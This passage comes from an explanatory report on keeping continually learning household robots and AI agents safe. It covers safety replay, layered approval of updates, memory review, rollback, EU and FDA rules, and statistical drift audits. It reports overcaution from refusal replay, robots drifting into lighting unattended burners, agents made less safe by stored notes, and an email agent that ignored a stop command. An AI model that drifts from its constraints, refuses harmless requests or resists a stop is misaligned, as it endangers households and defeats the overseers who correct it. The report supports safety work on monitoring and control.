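Li and colleagues combine this loss with a store that takes in a random fifth of each new task's data and drops the oldest examples when full. After each task, they also keep only the strongest directions of the change in the weights and halve the part that overlaps with changes from earlier tasks.

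LifeAlign reports an experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B was trained on six sets of preferences in sequence, including helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness. Another model graded its answers on all six. The average was 57.4 out of 100 with LifeAlign, 49.1 with plain replay and 39.7 with neither. Scores on the earlier tasks fell by 6.7 points under plain replay and rose by 1.3 under LifeAlign. Most of this gain came from cleaning up the weights. That step alone almost eliminated the fall, while with the new loss alone, scores still fell by 4.5 points. On Mistral-7B, LifeAlign led plain replay by less than one point.

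These grades measure answer quality, and Li and colleagues report no unsafe rate. A model could raise its average grade while carrying out more hazardous requests. Li and colleagues also drop the oldest examples, which would be a poor rule for protected behaviours.

### Replay in robot policies

Researchers have mostly used replay in robots to preserve skills. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* reports that, in simulated tests with a replay buffer of 100 samples, two large pretrained policies forgot far less than two small ones trained from scratch. The large policies had average forgetting scores of 0.12 and 0.18, and the small ones 0.46 and 0.52.

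With a small replay store, a robot can keep moving competently but attach an old instruction to a new goal, which matters for constraints. In *Beyond Expert Replay*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) taught a simulated robot to put a bowl on a stove, then to put it on a cabinet while replaying 100 stored frames from the first task. In two training runs, the robot succeeded at the stove task in 43 and 39 of 50 trials before learning the second task. Afterwards, when told to put the bowl on the stove, it put the bowl on the cabinet in 47 and 49 of 50 trials.

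Doubling the number of replayed examples in each update did not fix this. Chen and colleagues give a proof of why it might not. If two policies behave identically in every stored example and differ everywhere else, they have the same training loss, so replaying the stored examples more often can't favour one over the other. Their measurements fit the proof, since the robot's responses had changed more on frames outside the store than on stored frames from the same demonstrations, 22 times as much in one run and 68 times as much in the other.

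Chen and colleagues combine replay with an output anchor. Before each new task, they freeze a copy of the policy. During training, they give this copy images from the new task with old instructions, and train the robot to match the copy's responses. This reduced forgetting in several simulated test suites without storing more old recordings. But each frozen copy is only the previous version of the policy, so the anchor changes with every task, and Chen and colleagues note that the copy's responses may be wrong. For a constraint, it would be better to match the approved baseline's responses.

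All of this work concerns skills. HazardArena comes closest to safety replay. It added refusals to a physical arm's training, which cut completed hazards from 39.6% to 0.4%, but this was a single round of training. No published study appears to have replayed safety examples through a series of robot updates. Replay would probably help, because robot policies are trained by the same procedure as language models. The 5% figure may not carry over, though, because a robot has to recognise hazards from images, and the bowl experiment shows that a few stored frames cover very little of what it will see.

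### Brief value training before each release

Developers of a system that keeps learning in use could repeat some of its value training before each new version. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests a small amount of training on the intended character before a daily release, "similar to" a protocol it attributes to Jackson et al. (2026). That citation almost certainly refers to Jackson and colleagues' account of the coding assistant Composer, published on 26 March 2026.

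That account contains no value training. The five-hour cycle that Jackson and colleagues describe shows that a company can retrain and release a model several times a day. Daily value training is the essay's own idea, and nobody appears to have tested it.

Related results are mixed. Ten safety examples were enough to restore refusals in Guo and colleagues' models, which suggests that a short session could work. But when Shao and colleagues gave a self-trained model a round of safety training, its rate of safe responses rose by only about three points.

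Each session has to remove enough of the accumulated change for the rule to hold. Suppose a day's learning raises the two-weight robot's empty-kitchen score by 0.1, starting from its approved value of −0.5. If the evening session removes half of the accumulated change, the score settles into a cycle between −0.4 and −0.3, and the rule holds. If the session removes only a tenth, the score passes zero on the seventh day.

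Mixing value examples into the day's training seems safer than adding them afterwards, because the weights then have to suit both the old values and the new task. A separate session at the end could also undo some of the new skill. Its one advantage is that it can use the same approved examples whatever the day's data contained.

### Too much caution, learned too narrowly

Replaying refusals can teach a system to refuse too much. Alssum and colleagues tested their models on harmless requests that sound harmful. After training on data that was one-tenth harmful, the models trained with DER refused 8.9% to 16.1% of them, compared with about 1% after ordinary fine-tuning. The original safety training had included harmless look-alikes, but as they describe it, DER's store held only harmful requests with refusals. Refusal memories have a similar effect on Zhao and colleagues' household agents.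 Replaying each empty-kitchen example with its occupied-kitchen partner should reduce the problem, though no one has measured this in a robot.

Repeating a small set of scenes can also teach the robot the wrong rule. With 500 reserved places and 50 stored scenes, the robot sees each scene ten times per update. It may learn to decline to cook only when it sees the white tiles and red pot of the maker's test kitchen, and still cook in any other empty room. This robot would pass a test that reuses the stored scenes, so testers need some scenes that never enter the training data.

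### Recordings of the home

The best examples for a household's robot come from that household, but they are also the most private. Recordings of an empty kitchen, for instance, can reveal when nobody is home. Li and colleagues give privacy as a reason for developing a version of their method that doesn't use stored data. A maker can avoid much of the problem by staging protected scenes in its own test kitchens and using home recordings only for preferences and skills. The staged scenes will match each home less closely, but the maker can keep them if a family asks for its data to be deleted.

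Storing old examples is fairly easy. An uncompressed colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for these models, takes about 150 kilobytes, so 100 frames fit in 15 megabytes. Full recordings of a thousand ten-second scenes from two cameras, at ten frames a second, would take about 30 gigabytes before compression. The harder problem is that few robots can train a large model on board, so the examples usually have to be stored in the maker's data centre, where the training happens.

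### Labels that go out of date

Replay relies on the old answers still being right. *To Retain or to Adapt?* (2026) compares learners that train on both old and new data against learners that concentrate on new data. The old data helped a great deal when the world changed slowly, as in a set of photographs taken between 2004 and 2014. When the tasks changed sharply, as in a series of ten simulated robot-arm tasks, the old data gave no advantage and sometimes made results worse.

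A safety example can go out of date in several ways. If the robot gets a new hand, the stove rule still holds, but the recorded movement for withdrawing from the knob may now knock over the pot. The maker should then keep the label and record the movement again. If someone approves a change to the rule itself because of a new stove, the maker should retire the old examples. Examples can also go out of date because, as *Beyond Static Models* observes, regulations, cultural norms and newly discovered failures all change what developers want a model to do.

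It therefore makes sense to refresh the store after certain events as well as on a schedule. Each example should be labelled with its date, the rule it illustrates, the robot's hardware and the relevant facts about the home. When the robot's hand, the stove or a member of the household changes, software can then list the examples that depend on it for someone to review.

The examples of permitted behaviour need this review most. An outdated refusal usually makes the robot too cautious, and its owner will complain. But suppose the store contains a recording, made before the baby was born, of the robot putting the bleach in a low cupboard. The recording is labelled a success, so every update trains the robot to do it again.

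## Approving, refusing and undoing an update

Anchoring and replay make training less likely to damage a constraint, but someone still has to decide whether a robot in a family's kitchen should run the updated weights. Gao and colleagues distinguish releasing new weights from activating them on a particular robot, so a maker can approve a version for its fleet and still withhold it from one robot with a worn wrist joint.

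### One update through five layers

Nguyen and colleagues propose five layers of defence for a humanoid robot that changes itself, starting with the tests that need the fewest resources. They combined existing research to design these layers and do not describe a working robot. An update meant to make the kitchen robot faster at soup, trained on recordings of fifty dinners, will illustrate what each layer does.

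The first layer limits how much one update may change the robot's weights, so that a harmful change is small enough to notice and reverse. It would stop a soup update if a corrupted recording had made the change too large. A limit of 0.25 per update would not have protected the two-weight robot, whose four updates moved w₁ by 0.20, 0.16, 0.13 and 0.10. All four would have passed, including the one that led the robot to light the burner.

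Nguyen and colleagues want the limit to tighten when predictions are uncertain. After a technician replaces the gripper, for example, the layer should allow only small corrections to the robot's grasp at first, then larger ones as the robot gains experience. The weakness is that confident systems get the most freedom even when they are wrong.

Two experiments with the Unitree G1 humanoid applied such limits in different ways. In one, researchers built a safety constraint into the training, and the robot learned to climb stairs and avoid obstacles without a separate filter. In the other, a simple physics-based planner chose the footholds and a learned component adjusted them, and the robot crossed a 20-centimetre-wide beam twenty times without failing. The second design seems better suited to a robot that keeps learning, because later training doesn't change the planner.

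Next, the new version runs in a physics simulator or a world model. This catches spilled pans, collisions and falls without putting anyone at risk. GaussGym, one of the simulators in the survey, can build a scene from an iPhone scan, so the maker could try the soup update in a copy of the family's own kitchen. But a simulator can't show a hazard it doesn't represent, and the one Chang and colleagues used didn't model heat or fire. A world model can also be wrong without warning, because nothing checks its predictions against a real kitchen.

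The third layer refuses any update that makes a protected behaviour worse. It is the only one of the five that checks directly for a lost constraint. Nguyen and colleagues introduced this requirement as a safety version of the forgetting problem, and when they wrote in September 2026, they knew of no humanoid system that enforced it. A company could have built one since then, or built one without publishing it. The most similar method is probably SafeAdapt, which keeps a policy's weights inside a region proved safe, but its tests were in small simulated games.

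Testing even a complete list of protected behaviours requires choosing how many scenes to run. If 299 randomly chosen empty-kitchen scenes produce no failure, the maker can be 95% confident that the unsafe rate is below 1%. The more conservative formula for certified regions requires 15,000 scenes. With only 100 scenes, a version that lights the burner in 2% of empty kitchens has a 13% chance of passing without a failure. If the maker keeps adjusting and resubmitting such an update, it has a 51% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. The evaluator should therefore record every refusal and require more scenes after each one.

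Tests can also reject harmless updates. If there are twenty protected behaviours, and the test for each has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, about 64% of harmless updates would fail at least one test. One larger follow-up test, with its size fixed in advance, can separate false alarms from real losses. Every test needs to compare the update with the approved baseline rather than the previous version, because small losses can add up over many approved updates.

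The fourth layer checks that the robot's objectives still match what its operator and users intend. This check matters most when software writes the objectives. Eureka, which uses a language model to write reward functions for simulated robots, outperformed expert-designed rewards on 83% of tasks. Its rewards are code, so a reviewer can read them. If the soup update came with a reward that subtracts a point for every minute before dinner, a reviewer could see that it doesn't account for an empty kitchen.

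A reward can also look sensible and still have a loophole, and the soup recordings contain no written objective to review. The owner may even want what the update does, since dinner arrives sooner. A failure in the third layer must therefore stand even when the update matches the owner's wishes.

Human control is the outermost of the five layers. People can pause learning, restore an earlier version, or lock a component, such as a tested walking controller, so that no update can alter it. This is the only layer still available after the robot has adopted an update. It fails if nobody is watching, or if the pause command passes through the software that has gone wrong, as Summer Yue found when her email agent did not respond to her command to stop.

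Pausing learning is different from stopping the robot. An emergency stop halts the arm, but the software may still record the task as a failure and learn to avoid whatever made someone press the button. A maker needs both controls, and a reviewer should check the record of a stop before it is used for training.

Software could take over some of the supervision. ShieldAgent turns written safety policies into rules that a program can apply, then checks another agent's actions against them. It caught 90.1% of violations in tests. Nguyen and colleagues suggest a version for humanoids that checks proposed updates against robot-safety standards. If that version caught the same share of violations, it would miss about one in ten.

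### Testing the new version with everything around it

Testing only the policy after a soup update can miss failures in the robot's monitor, safety filter and fallback. The update changes only the policy, but all three depend on how the policy behaves.

Suppose, for example, that the old policy took 2 seconds to reach for the stove knob and turn it. The monitor needs 0.5 seconds to recognise that the kitchen is empty, and the fallback needs another second to stop the arm and withdraw it, so the whole intervention takes 1.5 seconds, which is soon enough. After the soup update, the arm makes the same movement in 1.2 seconds. The monitor still recognises empty kitchens and the fallback still withdraws the arm, so each passes its own test, but the arm now lights the burner before they can stop it.

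*Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots controlled by vision-language-action models, reports that researchers currently study guardrails, monitors and physical fail-safes in isolation. It calls for a single design that combines them and settles conflicts between them. For example, a filter might command a kitchen robot to back away from a toddler while the fallback commands it to put a hot pan down on the nearest surface, which is beside the toddler, so someone has to decide beforehand which command takes priority.

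A filter can also hide a policy that is getting worse. If the filter intervened in 3 of 100 test runs with the old version and in 30 with the new one, both versions may still finish every run without touching anyone, but the new one depends on a part that used to be a backup. Testers should count interventions as well as accidents, and run the policy in simulation with the filter switched off.

Several updates may also arrive together. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a badly scheduled update can destabilise a robot even when each change is acceptable by itself, because changing one part alters the conditions in which the others work. If the maker approves a new camera module and the soup update separately, nobody has tested the robot with both installed. Approval should therefore apply to a named combination of policy, perception, memory, planner, body model and safety software.

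Testing every combination in every situation is impossible, so Li and colleagues call for safety regression suites, fixed collections of tests that efficiently show how behaviour has changed between versions. The paired scenes described earlier could form the core of a suite for the stove rule.

### When a worn body misleads the simulator

A simulator calculates what a robot with certain joints, motors and sensors would do. If the real robot has changed, the results may be accurate only for the robot as it was before.

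To shut off the burner, the robot has to turn the knob at least 90 degrees. The old version commands a turn of 96 degrees, and the soup update commands 92 to save a moment. Both versions shut off the gas in a simulator that assumes an unworn wrist. But this robot's wrist is worn and loses 4 degrees on every turn, so the old version turns the knob 92 degrees and shuts off the gas, while the new one turns it only 88 and leaves a small flame burning.

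Nguyen and colleagues treat an outdated body model as a fifth route to unsafe behaviour, added to the four that Shao and colleagues identified in software agents (the model, memory, tools and workflows). An outdated body model can also undermine the other defences, since simulated tests use it to predict the robot's movements.

The maker could measure the wrist, for instance by having the robot turn a test dial, and then simulate a range of wear instead of a single value. With up to 5 degrees of lost movement, the old version still turns the knob 91 degrees but the update turns it only 87, so the update correctly fails the simulated test. Li and colleagues list sensor noise, communication delays and uncertain motors as other differences between simulation and reality, so a short trial on the physical robot is still necessary. Because wear differs between homes, each robot should pass its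 own check before it activates a released version.

### Entries in memory are updates too

A robot can write a note in a second, without any of these checks, and act on it the next day. In Zhao and colleagues' simulated households, harmless notes alone raised the rate of unsafe behavior in models whose weights never changed. Notes therefore need their own approval process, but a family can't wait for a laboratory test for every routine change, such as a new dinner time.

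One solution is to sort entries by what they could affect. Preferences can go into fixed fields, such as a time or a level of spice, and take effect immediately. Lessons in free text can wait in a separate area until the next round of tests. The table gives examples.

| Proposed entry | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Dinner at eight on Fridays" | Accept | It is a preference, and the owner can edit it |
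| "The blue pan slips in my gripper" | Accept until the gripper changes | It depends on the current hardware |
| "Tonight the owner is watching the pot through the hatch" | Label with the speaker's name and delete after dinner | It is a temporary permission |
| "Soup stayed hot in the empty kitchen and everyone was pleased" | Keep for investigators, but never retrieve for planning | It records a broken rule as a success |
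| "Electric stoves don't need watching" | Refuse | It reinterprets a protected behaviour |

Each entry should separate what the robot observed from what it concluded. Gao and colleagues give the example of a gripper that closes without securing a cup. The cause can't be determined from a record of the missed grasp alone. The robot may have had an outdated estimate of the cup's position, chosen a poor grip or moved too late. If it writes "this cup is too slippery", it stores a guess that a later robot may read as a fact.

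Zhao and colleagues' agents became less safe when they retrieved more lessons at once, so checking entries one at a time isn't enough. The tests of protected behaviours should run with the whole memory loaded, and the software should save a dated copy of each version of the memory that passes.

Expiry dates limit how long a bad note can do harm, but they suit preferences and permissions better than warnings. A warning that a toddler can now open the oven door should stay until someone confirms that it is out of date. By the time an owner deletes a bad note, the robot may have summarised it in another note, shared it with the fleet or used it in training. Deleting the original may then change very little unless every note has a record of where it came from and where it was used.

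### When someone finds drift

Suppose an owner finds that a robot has left a burner lit in an empty kitchen, and its logs record earlier cases. The first step is to disable the stove function and stop all learning, including new memory entries and uploads to any shared store. The maker should then copy the weights, memory, settings and logs before anyone repairs the robot, because restoring an old version can destroy the evidence of what went wrong.

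The maker then restores a version that passes the stove tests today. This may not be the last version before the complaint, since the drift probably began earlier. All the parts should come from one tested combination except the body model, which needs fresh measurements because the robot's wrist has worn since last spring.

Once the robot is safe, investigators can look for the cause. If the maker saved 64 successive versions, they can test one in the middle, discard the half that can't contain the change, and repeat, finding the first failing version in about six rounds. This works well for a sudden fault, but it can identify the wrong update when the drift was gradual. In the two-weight robot, the search would identify the fourth update, which moved the empty-kitchen score by only 0.10, although the first moved it by 0.20. Investigators should therefore record how close each version came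 to lighting the burner, as well as whether it did.

Memories are easier to examine. The retrieval log lists which notes the robot had in its context on the bad evenings, and testers can remove them, one at a time and in groups, and rerun the same scenes. With training data, the fault may not come from any harmful example. The two-weight robot's recordings were all harmless, so deleting some of them wouldn't help, but adding empty-kitchen examples would.

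The maker can also skip the rollback and retrain the damaged version. This may only partly repair it, which was the result Gulati and Raval got after narrow fine-tuning. Either way, the maker should test the repaired robot on scenes that were not used in the diagnosis.

Learning should restart only after the maker has fixed the process that allowed the change, because the household will go on producing the same signals. If the robot's caution is a Rescorla-Wagner association like the one in the earlier example, then once restored to full strength it will last for seven uneventful uses of the stove before it fails again.

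### What the rest of the fleet does

The right response depends on how the fault could have spread. If the cause is in weights that every robot shares, every robot has it. Li and colleagues warn in their safety survey that a common version can produce correlated errors across a fleet, so one confirmed case is reason to disable the stove function everywhere. If the cause is a note in a shared memory, the maker needs to find the robots that retrieved it and any notes they wrote as a result. If it is a private note in one home, the other robots can keep operating, but the maker should check whether similar habits have produced similar notes.

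Rolling back the whole fleet in one night is itself a large update. The old version may never have run with the current cameras, or on wrists as worn as the robots' are now. Switching off one function first is usually safer. The maker can then restore the old version in a small group of homes before the rest.

The same caution applies to ordinary releases, but a small trial can miss a rare fault. If an update makes robots light an unattended burner once in every 1,000 robot-days, a week's trial in 100 homes has about a 50% chance of showing it. Reaching a 95% chance takes roughly 3,000 robot-days, or a month in those 100 homes. The homes must also be ones where people leave the kitchen while the robot is cooking.

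### What a rollback loses

Restoring the robot's version from three months ago removes everything it has learned since, good and bad. The robot forgets how to use the new oven and goes back to burning the rice. It may also become less safe in some respects. If the baby has learned to crawl since then, the restored robot may not look for anyone on the floor.

Keeping skills in modules and household facts in readable notes, as suggested earlier, reduces this loss, because the maker can remove the soup module and keep the note about the baby. Saving copies often also helps, and copies of modules take less storage. Ninety daily copies of OpenVLA, at about 14 gigabytes each, would need 1.26 terabytes, while ninety copies of a module with a hundredth as many weights would need under 13 gigabytes.

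Software can't reverse a burn or a kitchen fire. Li and colleagues make the same point about unsafe robot actions in general, and it is the main reason approval matters more for a robot than for a chatbot, where the maker can often withdraw a bad version before it does lasting damage. SafeFall, which Nguyen and colleagues place beneath their five layers, offers some last-resort protection. It predicts when a humanoid is about to fall and changes its posture to protect vulnerable parts. This limits damage to the robot, but it doesn't help if a pot catches fire an hour after the robot has left the room.

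Rolling back an update doesn't undo the habits people formed while it was in place. A family that has spent months letting the robot watch pots on the stove may keep leaving them unattended after the robot has gone back to refusing the task.

### The law on machines that change after approval

Product safety law traditionally assumes that a machine stays the same after approval. European law has begun to deal with machines that change, but as of early December 2026 most of the relevant rules do not yet apply.

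| European Union rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation, including outside assessment of learning safety functions | 20 January 2027 |
| AI Act requirements for high-risk uses listed in its Annex III, such as certain biometric systems | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act requirements for high-risk AI in the regulated products listed in its Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
| New AI requirements inside the Machinery Regulation | By 2 August 2028 |

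The first date comes from EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency. The others come from *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which postponed the AI Act's high-risk requirements because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Under the same regulation, most of the AI Act no longer applies directly to machinery, and the European Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation. According to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, the amendments to the Machinery Regulation do not change its January 2027 start date. Until then, a 2006 directive applies, which has no special category for machines that learn.

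According to a European Parliament summary, the Machinery Regulation requires an outside body to assess six categories of product. Two of them cover what the Regulation calls "self-evolving" behaviour. They are safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning, and machinery with such systems built in, where the learning system performs a safety function. A learned detector that cuts the stove's power when the kitchen is empty would probably qualify. A cooking policy that has learned not to light the burner is harder to classify, although it may be the only thing preventing a fire. The rule gives makers a reason to put safety functions in parts that don't learn, which is also sound engineering.

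For machines that do evolve, the regulation requires safety functions to stay within the limits set in the manufacturer's risk assessment, including while the machine is learning. The machine must be correctable at all times. The manufacturer must also enable recording of the safety system's decisions and keep the records for a year, which would help anyone tracing drift.

A kitchen robot may not count as machinery in this sense. The EU's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), excludes household appliances for domestic use that come under the EU's rules on low-voltage or radio equipment. A robot vacuum cleaner fits that description, but a humanoid that cooks, cleans and carries things is a new kind of appliance and may not fit. If a kitchen robot is excluded from the regulation, the AI Act could apply directly to its AI through the radio equipment rules, provided it meets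 the Act's other conditions for high-risk products.

The other legal question is when a change requires a new approval. As adopted in 2024, the AI Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification" of a high-risk system. For systems that keep learning, it exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and documented at the first assessment. It also requires developers of such systems to reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into later inputs. The Commission must carry over this duty, among others, to machinery, but it need not carry over the exemption for planned changes, because that is in a different part of the Act.

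The Machinery Regulation has its own definition of a substantial modification. A change counts only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it and it creates a new hazard or increases a risk. It must also require either new protective devices that involve changing the safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong. It is hard to tell whether a weakened stove rule meets this definition, because the manufacturer planned for the robot to learn but did not plan this particular change. Even a serious drift could fall outside the definition if the remedy is retraining rather than a new guard.

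Products that stay directly under the AI Act raise a similar problem. If a maker sells the first unit of a model before the high-risk rules apply, later units are exempt from those rules as long as the design does not change significantly. The European Union's amending regulation does not specify whether hundreds of small learned changes can together count as a significant change.

The United States has a more detailed procedure for medical devices, although it wouldn't cover a kitchen robot. Since the law changed in December 2022, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has been able to approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with a device. Under FDA guidance finalised in December 2024, the plan should include a description of the planned modifications, a protocol for developing, testing and introducing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The manufacturer can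 then make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. A change outside the plan may need fresh approval.

A plan of this kind for the kitchen robot might allow updates to its grip and recipes, require 299 empty-kitchen scenes without a failure before each release, and forbid any learning in the stove cut-off. The regulator would have examined the tests and pass marks as well as the manufacturer's intention to update. Under the Machinery Regulation's definition, by contrast, it can be enough that the manufacturer foresaw the change.

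Nguyen and colleagues also find it unclear who is responsible when a behaviour that a robot evolved by itself injures someone. The EU's new product liability directive partly resolves this. It is due to cover products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and courts deciding whether a product was defective will have to consider the effect of its ability to keep learning. A family claiming for a burned kitchen would still want to know which version of the robot was running at the time and what was in its memory.

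## Auditing values that change gradually

A robot can pass every approval test and still become much less safe if each update weakens a constraint by less than the test can detect. Suppose the approved baseline version of the kitchen robot carries out 1% of hazardous test instructions, and each update may add half a percentage point to that rate. After twenty approved updates, the rate could reach 11%.

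To detect a rise from p₁ to p₂ reliably, a tester has to run roughly this many tests on each version:

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The value 1.645 limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real rise. For a single update, p₁ is 0.01 and p₂ is 0.015, so n is 6.18 × 0.0247 / 0.000025, or about 6,100. For the whole change, p₁ is still 0.01 but p₂ is 0.11, so n is 6.18 × 0.1078 / 0.01, or about 67. If each scene takes two minutes on a physical robot, 6,100 scenes take more than eight days of continuous testing, while 67 take just over two hours.

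| After update | Unsafe rate | Tests per version, compared with the previous version | Tests per version, compared with the approved baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5% | 6,100 | 6,100 |
| 2 | 2.0% | 8,500 | 1,800 |
| 4 | 3.0% | 13,200 | 600 |
| 10 | 6.0% | 26,800 | 160 |
| 20 | 11.0% | 47,500 | 67 |

As the robot gets worse, comparing each version with its predecessor gets harder, because chance makes the number of failures vary more when failures are common. Comparing each version with the approved baseline gets easier, and because the baseline doesn't change, the maker can test it thoroughly once and reuse the result. If the maker knows the baseline's 1% failure rate precisely, 27 scenes are enough to detect the rise to 11%, with two unsafe results triggering an alarm.

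In the approval example, it took 299 clean scenes to put the unsafe rate below 1%. More generally, a robot with an unsafe rate of p passes n independent tests without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This probability falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so n tests without a failure give a 95% upper bound of about 3/n on the unsafe rate. After 67 clean scenes, the robot's unsafe rate could still be 4.5%, more than four times the baseline's.

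### Adding up weak evidence

Many small audits can reveal a trend that none of them reveals alone. One way to combine them is a running-sum alarm, or CUSUM, which goes back to work by the statistician E. S. Page in 1954. After audit t, the auditor calculates

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k)

Here xₜ is the number of unsafe results and k is an allowance for those that occur by chance. The sum starts at zero and never falls below it, so a long run of good results can't offset a later decline.

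Suppose each audit has 100 scenes. The baseline should fail about one scene, and the maker wants to act if the number of failures reaches three, so k is 2. The alarm sounds when the sum reaches 4.

| Audit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe results | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Running sum | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The ninth audit sets off the alarm. If the unsafe rate had stayed at 1%, this rule would give a false alarm about once in 580 audits. A rule that triggered only when a single audit had five or more failures would give false alarms twice as often and would have missed this decline.

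Repeating an ordinary significance test after every new result makes it much less reliable, because each repetition can raise a false alarm. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, measured this for language models that grade other systems' answers. A test with a nominal 5% error rate, repeated at every new observation, raised a false alarm on 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed. Li instead used a method based on betting, in which the auditor starts with a stake of one and bets against the claim that nothing has changed, at odds that are fair if the claim is true. If nothing has changed, the chance that the stake ever grows twentyfold is at most 5%, however often the auditor checks.

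*Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) recommends this kind of continuous monitoring for deployed language models and lists possible responses to an alarm, from recalibration to suspending a single feature. It adds that earlier guarantees about the system may have to be suspended and re-established after such a change. If monitoring raises an alarm about how a kitchen robot uses the stove, the robot should therefore lose permission to use the stove until someone has retested the robot.

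### How to carry out an audit

The auditor pauses learning, including new memory entries, so that the robot can't change halfway through the tests. Software then copies the robot's full state, including the weights, added modules, memory, perception, planner, body model and the settings of the learning procedure. The family's robot can go back to work once the copy is complete. The auditor tests the copy, then discards anything the copy learned from the tests. Some tests still have to run on the family's robot, with its worn wrist.

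*RADE* (2026), a proposal for managing language-model systems, recommends testing every update on both a fixed set of cases and a fresh one. It also suggests measuring change as the share of cases in which two versions choose different types of outcome.

Suppose that, in the same 1,000 scenes, the approved robot acts unsafely in 10 and the current one in 15. The net increase is only five, but 12 scenes could have become unsafe while seven became safe. The share of scenes that changed is then 1.9%, and the auditor has 12 specific failures to examine. Testing both versions on the same scenes can also reduce the number of scenes needed. If an update made 0.5% of scenes unsafe and changed nothing else, about 1,340 shared scenes would be enough to detect it, compared with 6,100 for each version if the scenes were unrelated.

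Updates can change many individual test results while barely changing the average. In *ContinualDrive*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) updated two software planners for self-driving cars with recorded traffic data, one group of scenarios at a time. They then tested the updated planners in simulation. A planner passed a scenario if it caused no collision, stayed on the road in the right direction and made reasonable progress. In 12 training runs of one planner, PlanTF, later updates changed many results on scenario groups it had already learned. 116 results went from pass to fail and 117 went from fail to pass, which nearly cancel out in an average.

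The usual measure of forgetting also failed to detect PlanTF's decline. It compares a model's final score on each group with its score just after learning that group. By this measure, PlanTF had lost 0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is indistinguishable from no change. Compared with the version originally in service, it had lost 0.135. Almost all the decline had happened by the time PlanTF finished learning each group, so it was already included in the usual measure's baseline.

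To be informative, the tests also had to let the planners drive, just as tests of household models have to let the models control a robot. Six of the 12 final PlanTF versions looked better than the original when Li and colleagues only compared planned routes with recorded ones, but all 12 scored worse when they controlled the simulated car.

With 56 scenarios, the experiment could reliably detect only changes of about 0.14 to 0.17, so it could miss smaller losses. Two versions of the other planner showed no detectable loss on that set, but on 630 scenarios they scored 0.820 and 0.829, compared with 0.851 for the original. Without reported margins of error for the larger set, these small differences are only suggestive.

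An audit can also find improvement. *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (2026) describes a simulated agent that stores lessons about hazards. The experimenters froze its memory after every 20 training episodes and ran the same 90 test episodes each time. The initial lessons raised the share of tasks it completed safely from 17.8% to 20.0%, but lowered overall task success from 63.3% to 60.0%, because of actions such as turning off a tap before the cup was full. Both rates then rose as the agent refined its lessons. Its memory recorded when and how to deal with a hazard, whereas the household agents that became less safe had mostly stored lessons about finishing tasks.

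After the tests, the auditor needs a record of what the robot learned to trace a change in behaviour to a cause. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, recommends recording which evidence a system selected, rejected or could not obtain. It cautions that a decline doesn't by itself show that learning in general is unsafe, because the problem may be how the system chose, approved or activated a particular lesson. Nguyen and colleagues report that there is still no agreed way to audit changes a humanoid robot has made to itself.

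### When to audit again

Audit timing should depend on how much a robot has learned as well as on elapsed time, because one robot may make 300 changes to itself in a month and another only three. The maker can require an audit after, for example, three months, four weight updates or 200 new memory entries, whichever comes first. A hardware change, an accident or a new household member should also trigger an audit.

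The table of sample sizes can help set these limits. If the maker expects the unsafe rate to grow by at most half a percentage point per update and wants to catch a rate of 3%, it should audit at least every four updates and run about 600 scenes on each version. That still gives only an 80% chance of detection at the fourth update. The limit of 200 memory entries is harder to justify, because nobody has measured how much drift to expect from each entry. Zhao and colleagues retested their simulated household agents every 20 steps, which suits an experiment but might be impractical in thousands of homes.

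Another trigger could be a limit on the measured distance from the approved baseline. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's 2026 essay *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* calls such limits drift bounds and suggests that crossing one should automatically start a new evaluation. The distance has to reflect behaviour around the constraint, because in the two-weight example a fairly small change in one weight was enough to make the robot light the burner.

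Audits that are too far apart can miss damage that later learning repairs. De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022), in *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning*, found that networks often forget earlier tasks when they start a new one and then recover. They called this temporary drop the stability gap, and testing only at the end of each task misses it.

The driving experiment produced a more lasting example. Training one planner's add-on modules on a group of scenarios labelled "stationary" made it drive much worse in other scenarios. When that update came last, the final version scored 0.318, compared with 0.823 for the original. When it came first instead, later updates repaired most of the damage and the final version scored 0.776. In that second case, a maker that audited only the final version would not have known that its cars had driven badly for a while. Every version released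 to users therefore needs its own test, even if a better one will soon replace it.

### Robots that have learned different things

After a year of learning in different homes, the robots in a fleet are no longer the same, so one robot cannot represent them all. An average across the fleet can also hide a few dangerous robots. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026), a study of software agents that revise their own stored instructions, found that failures to retain earlier abilities were concentrated in a small number of learning histories. Average performance could improve while individual agents got much worse.

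Suppose one robot in 50 now acts unsafely in 50% of tests, while the others still do so in 1%. The fleet's average is then about 2%, which looks like a mild problem. If the maker has time for 3,000 tests, it could run 300 on each of ten robots, but there would be an 82% chance that none of the ten was dangerous. If it instead runs ten tests on each of 300 robots, the sample will almost certainly include several dangerous ones. Flagging every robot with at least three unsafe results would catch about 95% of the dangerous robots tested, with a 3% chance of wrongly flagging at least one of the others. The maker can then test the flagged robots more thoroughly.

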